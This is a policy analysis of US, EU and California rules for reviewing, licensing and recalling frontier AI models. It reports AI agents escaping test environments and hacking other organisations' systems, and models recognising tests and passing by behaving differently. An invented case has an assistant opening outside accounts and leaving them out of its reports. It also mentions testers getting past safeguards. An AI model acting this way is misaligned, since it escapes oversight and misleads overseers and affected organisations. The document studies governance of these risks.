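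The press has reported some of the framework's contents. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft. They asked to keep running A/B tests (giving different users different versions of a product to compare them) without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly covers only the most advanced proprietary models, which leaves out open-weight ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says that it also exempts cheaper AI software.

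Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the administration sent only an index of 30 records, all of which it was withholding.

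Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for it. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. Officials were apparently clearing lists of customers more than a month before they had a framework for it.

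CBS News reported in September that companies that take part do not have to publish the results or even disclose that they participated. Altman did say OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

Also in September, the US government reportedly asked companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute first. The institute tests frontier models for the British government and has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. If companies comply, the better-funded institute will see new models later, and anyone will be less likely to find a dangerous ability in time. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still do not know whether the framework itself restricts sharing with foreign governments.

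### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

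Unlike the June order, the accord applies during training, covers biological and chemical threats, and commits companies to ensuring that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The last commitment followed several incidents at signatory companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. These limited losses of control happened during testing, when a review tied to release may not have started.

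Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor and the results may not be comparable.

The government and the companies met again on December 3 and set some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee "will aim to" have met to review compliance. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but they may not learn what the auditors found, because companies have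 no legal duty to publish it.

### What happens to a company that declines?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. OpenAI's behaviour fits the first feature. It wanted to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but the government asked it not to, and it waited for approval.

The second is harder to establish. Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty, and neither of the June cases involved a company refusing a review. Anthropic had refused only to withdraw a model already on the market. The Center for American Progress treats the export order as an implicit threat against every later frontier model. The threat is plausible, since an official who can shut down a model three days after launch can presumably do the same to one whose developer skipped the review. But it is unsettled whether export law covers hosted models, so a company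 that sued might win.

Companies have reasons to accept a review rather than launch at once and risk a shutdown, even if the review would take longer. A full review can take 30 days, while Fable 5's customers lost access for about 19. But a company can use the review period to finish its own tests, and customers who have built products on a model suffer more from losing it than from getting it a few weeks late. The export letter also threatened criminal charges and had no end date. A company with government contracts has even more to lose by annoying officials.

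The review therefore works much like a licence for a large American company with a closed model that is good at hacking, at least while the company believes that Commerce would act against it. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so the review does not work this way for their developers. The White House's concession on A/B testing suggests that the companies also have some bargaining power.

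If this is a licence, it lacks most of the protections that applicants usually have, such as being able to read the criteria, knowing when to expect an answer, and being able to challenge a refusal. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the current secrecy would make it hard to find out.

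### What a licensing law has to settle

The idea of licensing frontier models is older than the dispute over Fable 5. In 2023, when the models' dangerous abilities were mostly a forecast, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues gave three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* why these models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread easily. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator with enforcement powers. They also discussed stronger options, including requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one.

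A statute that created such a licence would have to specify at least five things.

A law requiring review before release needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. The NSA's benchmark measures what matters, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. With a compute threshold, a company can tell before training starts whether its model will be covered. A law could combine the two, using compute to decide who must submit a model and tests to decide what happens next. It would also have to define when an updated model counts as a new one, because companies change their models often.

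Who bears the burden of proof may matter most. The law could require the company to show that its model is safe enough, as a drug company must before it can sell a medicine, or it could require the government to show that the model is too dangerous. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays off the market only when the burden is on the company.

The law should specify what evidence the company has to hand over. Testers learn much less from the finished product alone, with its safeguards on, than when they can also run the model with the safeguards off. The law must also specify whether the company's own test results count as evidence.

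A review deadline is of little use unless the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed agency will let models be released before it finishes testing them. If the company must keep waiting, officials can block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

Finally, the company needs a way to appeal. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision about a state board that licensed films, suggests what American courts might require. The court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period, and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech, so nobody knows whether these rules apply to AI models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licensing law should include free-speech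 protections anyway. If a court applied *Freedman*, Congress could not make developers prove that their weights are safe, as drug makers must do for new medicines.

*Governing AI R&D* (2025) raises the related question of what entitlement a laboratory has to build or release a model. American courts have generally given more protection to people losing a licence than to people applying for one. A company fighting a recall would therefore probably have stronger procedural rights than one waiting for approval.

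### Two current proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

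Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to obey such a law and might also gain from it. Part of his argument is that the risks are now clear enough for good rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, they were too vague, so Anthropic supported only transparency laws. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, changed that. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block a release.

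The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on June 4. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a safety plan, disclose the results of their risk assessments before each release, and hire an independent auditor every six months. The government would license the auditors but not the models, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In return, states could not regulate model development for three years.

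| | Executive Order 14409 | Amodei's proposal | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Those above a compute threshold | Those above 10^26 operations, from companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangers covered | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful autonomous action |
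| Who assesses the model | Government | Government agency or authorised private testers | The company, with licensed auditors checking compliance |
| Power to stop a release | None in the order | Yes | None described |
| Penalty | None in the order | Blocked or reversed release | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The draft's fines look small compared with what a frontier model can earn. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain $500 million from an unlawful release. At $1 million a day, fines for a single violation would take 500 days to reach that amount, even if the government was certain to catch it. Fines for several violations at once would reach it sooner. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency rules would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

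Other bills have followed, including H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier models. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is set to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, said in November that one of the committee's first hearings would be on AI risks.

### Arguments for and against a licence

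One argument for requiring a licence is that some releases cannot be undone. Fines and lawsuits come too late for those, so a state that wants to prevent the worst outcomes has to be able to refuse a release. Another is that a company that delays a risky model on its own loses customers to rivals that do not, while a licence requirement makes them all wait.

In 2026 the government held back two companies' models without a licensing law, which adds a more practical argument for having one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one, because a president can undo executive measures as easily as he makes them. Compared with what companies face now, even someone who dislikes licensing might prefer a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal.

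A common objection to licensing is that it protects large firms. A company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of a review, while a start-up may not survive a month's delay. The secrecy of the review framework makes this worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only the big companies have read the rules and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The Obernolte–Trahan draft exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue to address the cost. This helps competition but somewhat weakens containment, because fines deter small companies least. A better compromise would be to give every model above a compute threshold a cheap first test and fully review only those that do badly.

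Critics of the secrecy also say that it defeats the purpose of testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that tests cannot reassure people who know nothing about them, and that people will suspect cronyism whichever way a decision goes. Officials have a reason to hide the test questions, since companies could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the rest. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the government to publish its thresholds, time limits and outcomes, and points out that export controls already use public thresholds. Semafor's columnist, who is less worried, suspects that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives officials time to prepare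 for what is coming. If he is right, the review may well help defend computers, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a licence.

The most serious objection is that officials know less than the companies they would be judging. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and has been asked to report informally to the White House. An agency in that condition could not reliably evaluate several frontier models in a year, and companies would have reason to doubt its independence.

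More money would help the centre, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give it $300 million over three years, ten times its current rate of funding. Amodei proposes letting private testers do the work under government supervision. Private testers can pay enough to hire experts, but testers paid by the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient. The government would have to pay the testers itself or assign them to companies, and it would still need enough expertise to notice a bad test.

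### What a 30-day test can establish

A short test can show that a model is dangerous, for example if testers get it to break into a well-defended system. Testers can also check a company's claims and find weak safeguards. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information useful for planning an attack, with less than 12 hours of testing on each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, but a few trials were enough to show that the safeguards could fail.

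Showing that a model is safe is much harder. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, up to one attempt in 1,000 might still succeed, so a million such attempts in a month could produce as many as 1,000 dangerous answers. Real attackers do better because they share the prompts that work. Government testing before launch did not prevent the Fable 5 jailbreak.

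Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. A month gives testers little time to find the best prompts or connect the model to tools that make it more effective, while users have years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, so an unsafe model can pass by behaving differently during tests. This problem is worst for loss of control, because testers need to know whether a model would act against its operators when it has no sign of a test. By contrast, they can test hacking skill by asking for a difficult hack and checking whether it works.

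Some invented numbers show how much this matters to a legal decision. Say that one new frontier model in 20 is too dangerous to release, that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

A model that fails the test has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, because safe models are much more common. If the government must prove that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it has to allow the release of a model that failed. If the company must instead show that its model is at least 99% likely to be safe, the government has to block even a model that passed.

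A second, independent test would help, since the chance that a model is dangerous rises to about 77% if it fails both. But if dangerous models recognise and pass half the tests that would have caught them, the test catches only 40% of them, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 3.4%. Repeating the test may not help much in that case, because a model that recognised the first test will probably recognise the next.

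An approval based on such tests should therefore be provisional. A law could require a company to start with a small group of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and let the regulator withdraw approval if it found a problem that the testers had missed. This works for a hosted model, but the weights of an open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so the regulator would have to rely on the 30-day test alone.

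## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Union's AI Act already works in roughly this provisional way. A company can release a model without anyone's approval, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can later ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026. By early December it had sent AI companies formal questions but had not publicly used any of its stronger powers.

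### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and sets extra duties for those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission estimates that training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros.

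A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's abilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it can change the threshold. These powers partly answer the complaint that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date, but someone still has to notice a dangerous model that falls below it.

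The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market a provider. According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, all providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model while the company is still training it.

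Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers must address risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The American review, by contrast, tests only for hacking ability.

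Because the Act describes these duties in general terms, independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice on how to fulfil them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta was the best-known holdout in May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Signing does not prove that a company obeys the Act, but the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and told other companies to expect more questions.

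### What the Commission can demand

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. National authorities handle most other uses of AI. Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's enforcement powers.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

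*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so, when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the evaluators ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the company cannot study the tests and prepare its model for them. On paper, these rules give evaluators better access than any outside tester had in the American cases.

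Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also aims to take the product back from people who have it or disable it for them. For a hosted model, the two are nearly the same. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern. Article 93 does not attach that condition to a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", but a court would surely want to see evidence.

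Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four offences.

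For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. A company whose sales doubled from €10 billion to €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million.

Article 93 uses the word "request", and a provider would comply mainly to avoid a fine. The fine would not meet the deterrence condition for a company that expected to earn more than €600 million by keeping its model on the European market, even if the Commission was certain to impose the maximum. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would add up for as long as the company refused, but sets no rate for them, so it is unclear whether the Commission can use them.

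### An invented case, from complaint to recall

Velmora, a fictional American company with €20 billion in turnover, sells a hosted model to customers in Europe. In February, a Danish firm that has built an office assistant on the model notices that the assistant has been opening accounts on outside servers and leaving them out of its reports. This is a local loss of control, and nobody has been hurt yet.

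The Danish firm files a complaint through a European Commission channel for companies that build on general-purpose models (2026). The scientific panel reviews the evidence and votes by majority to issue an alert on March 1. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Velmora has no formal right to contest anything at this stage, because nobody has asked it to do anything.

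The AI Office talks to Velmora and gets vague answers. On March 15, the Commission sends a formal information request with a one-month deadline. Velmora can ask for more time if it gives reasons. Its lawyers may write the answers, but the company remains responsible for any that are misleading.

The answers do not explain the cause. The AI Office consults the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, and opens an evaluation. The Commission issues a decision listing the access Velmora must give. Velmora objects to one of the appointed experts, who worked for a competitor last year, and the Commission replaces her. By mid-June the evaluators have reproduced the behaviour.

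Velmora could offer to fix the problem. If the Commission accepts, it can make that commitment legally binding and close the case. But Velmora offers only a warning label, so the Commission proposes a withdrawal and recall. Under a recital to the Act (European Union, 2024), Velmora has the procedural rights that EU law gives makers of other products. These normally include a statement of reasons and at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases. The Commission makes its request in mid-July, four and a half months after the alert. Velmora can ask the EU's courts to annul the request, but it stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

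If Velmora keeps selling the model, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Velmora can see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted versions. The Commission then decides on the fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

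Anthropic had none of these rights in June, when the US Commerce Department sent it an order by letter, with no hearing and no appeal. But that order worked within hours, while the dates in Velmora's case would hold only if officials acted quickly at every step.

The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a first impression, from the evidence so far, that the provider has broken the Act. It could perhaps have used this power to stop Velmora's model in March. The power would be harder to use against a company that had done every required assessment and still produced a dangerous model, because there might be no breach.

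The interim power also has a legal weakness. The Commission set it out in its own July regulation, and none of the four articles mentions it. The Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and Velmora could argue that an emergency ban is more than an arrangement. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. No court has considered the question.

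### What the Commission had done by December 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when those are not enough. AI Office officials had held such talks for a year before August and planned, if anything, to hold more. Talks can fix a problem faster than a legal case, and a company may admit more in them. But they are private, so outsiders cannot tell what a company promised or whether it kept the promise.

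This approach was tested almost immediately last summer, when AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. The Commission therefore learned of the danger from the companies, but only after the break-ins.

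In late August the Commission sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Other questions went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

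In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been that summer, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

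The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by early December, four months after these powers took effect. It had not publicly asked any company to withdraw a model or fined any company under these rules.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. At the end of July the Commission said it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

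Critics have asked for far more staff. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If all 38 new people joined the safety unit, it would have about 80, half of what Pour Demain recommended. The comparison is rough because other units also do some of this work.

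A bigger budget would only partly solve the AI Office's hiring problems. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. The Commission also requires its employees to be EU citizens, and recruitment takes months. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, employed about 250 people by August 2025. The AI Office has since filled one important gap by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

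Expertise matters most when the Commission wants to examine a model directly. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 without getting access. The British institute had already tested the model. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after months of requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now compel access, but in September it was still building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, holding a copy of a company's weights would create another place from which someone could steal them.

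### How long a case might take

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that the Commission also enforces against the largest companies. The Commission opened its case against the social network X on December 18, 2023 and fined it €120 million almost two years later, on December 5, 2025, according to IO+'s *EU to investigate Musk's Grok AI over illegal content diffusion* (2026). The fine covered misleading design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The Commission was still investigating other parts of the case in January 2026, when it extended that investigation and opened a new one into X's AI tool, Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*.

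If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2027 and moves as fast as it did in the X case, it would impose a fine around the end of 2028. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one case. The AI Office may take longer because it has fewer people than the team behind the X case and its subject is more technical. But both companies have already disclosed a good deal of what happened, so there may be less to dispute.

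Two years is a long time in AI development. If the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, anyone could download a model with the abilities in question well before the company paid its fine.

A withdrawal need not take as long, because the Commission can use Article 93 or order interim measures without finishing a case for a fine. Companies also sometimes change their behaviour before they have to. In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and the Commission called the images unlawful. xAI, which makes Grok, restricted the tool in mid-January, before the formal investigation opened on January 26. But making these images was not Grok's main business, and Velmora would probably resist longer if the Commission wanted its most profitable model withdrawn.

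The Commission must also consider how the US government will react. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and President Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. In September, Google did change how it displays search results. But if each large fine risks a trade dispute, officials have another reason to settle for talks.

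### How far the rules reach inside a company

A dangerous model may do damage before its maker sells it, and the Act is unclear about models at that stage. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. On that reading, a company could train and test a model for a year without having to give the Commission a risk assessment.

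Other parts of the Act suggest that it also covers models before their release. The duty to notify starts during training, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the development of systemic-risk models as well as from their use. The Act has an exception for models that a company uses purely for its internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that systemic-risk models do not qualify. The Code of Practice asks signatories to manage risks over a model's entire life, including development before release. According to the Commission's answers to questions about the Act, the Code also covers how models behave when they act autonomously.

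A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. This interpretation lets the Commission pursue the summer's incidents, but it means the rules apply only after containment has failed. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

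On the most defensible reading, the Act's coverage depends on whether a model has been released and whether it is offered in Europe. A model already on sale in Europe stays under the Act while its maker also uses it internally. If a model is still in training, the company has to notify the Commission, but it is unclear whether its other duties apply before release. A model that an American company runs only in its own offices in California, and never offers in Europe, is probably outside the Act altogether.

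Even for models that the Act clearly covers, restriction, withdrawal and recall affect only whether a model is available on the market. Velmora could take its model off sale in Europe while its engineers in California keep using it to build the next one. To limit that internal use, the Commission would have to treat restricting it as a way of reducing risk under Article 93, and no company has yet faced such a demand.

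### The model keeps running elsewhere

After a European withdrawal, Velmora could still offer the model to customers in the United States or India. EU residents would lose access but remain exposed to its use elsewhere. A criminal in another country could use it against a hospital in Lyon, and agents that got loose on an American server could reach European computers as easily as before. The Commission has even less power over open-weight models, because the provider cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

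The usual reply is that the European market is too valuable to lose, so companies adopt European rules everywhere instead of running two versions of their business. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. There is some evidence of it in AI. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that leading developers had shown interest in using it as a baseline worldwide. Their interest is weak evidence, though, and companies may have signed partly because the Code resembled what they were already doing.

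Grok offers a more direct test, but the result is mixed. xAI stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. It separately blocked users from generating such images, but only in places "where it's illegal", according to Foo and Tabahriti (2026), in *EU launches investigation into Musk’s Grok over explicit AI images*. The first change apparently applied to everyone, but it followed condemnation around the world and a British investigation, so it can't be attributed to the EU alone. The second shows that a provider can choose to obey a local law only in the places where it applies.

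The effect is therefore likely to be stronger for duties to test and secure models than for orders to withdraw them. A company trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and would gain little by making a less safe version for Americans. If European rules lead it to test for loss of control or to protect its weights better, users everywhere benefit. Blocking a hosted model by location costs little by comparison, so a company that disagreed with a withdrawal would have good reason to comply only in Europe, unless it feared that other governments would follow.

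## State laws in California and New York

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the state can regulate frontier models where companies build them and use them internally. In 2024 its legislature voted to forbid companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed that bill and a year later signed a law that mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor had it rewritten as a disclosure law before it took effect.

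### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

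If there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable critical harm, its developer could not release it. The developer also could not use it internally, except to train it, test it or comply with the law. A company could therefore have kept studying a dangerous model but could not have used it to write code for the next one. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market does not clearly cover internal use.

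Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

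SB 1047 let each developer judge for itself whether its model was too risky, so it did not create a licence. The developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It also had to send the attorney general a signed risk assessment, but could do so up to 30 days after first releasing or using the model.

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and damages. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The bill also required courts to disregard corporate structures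 set up to avoid liability. This would have helped with the judgment-proof problem, since a developer could otherwise put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He said it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 1047 used size only to decide which companies had to assess their models, and its ban depended on the risk. A small model that controls hospital equipment may well be more dangerous than a large one that answers trivia questions, but the setting matters less for the harms the bill covered. An ordinary chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that escapes its operators' control may end up in places where nobody deployed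 it.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, still thinks the veto was a mistake. Wiener criticized the veto after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The state said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold in the law that Newsom signed instead. SB 1047's definition of an incident partly supports Wiener, because it included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

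### SB 53 and what counts as an incident

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and the legislature tried to carry out their recommendations in SB 53. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it took a "very light-touch approach". Lobbying by the technology industry weakened it further, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

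California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

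The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The federal review of models before release has no equivalent requirement.

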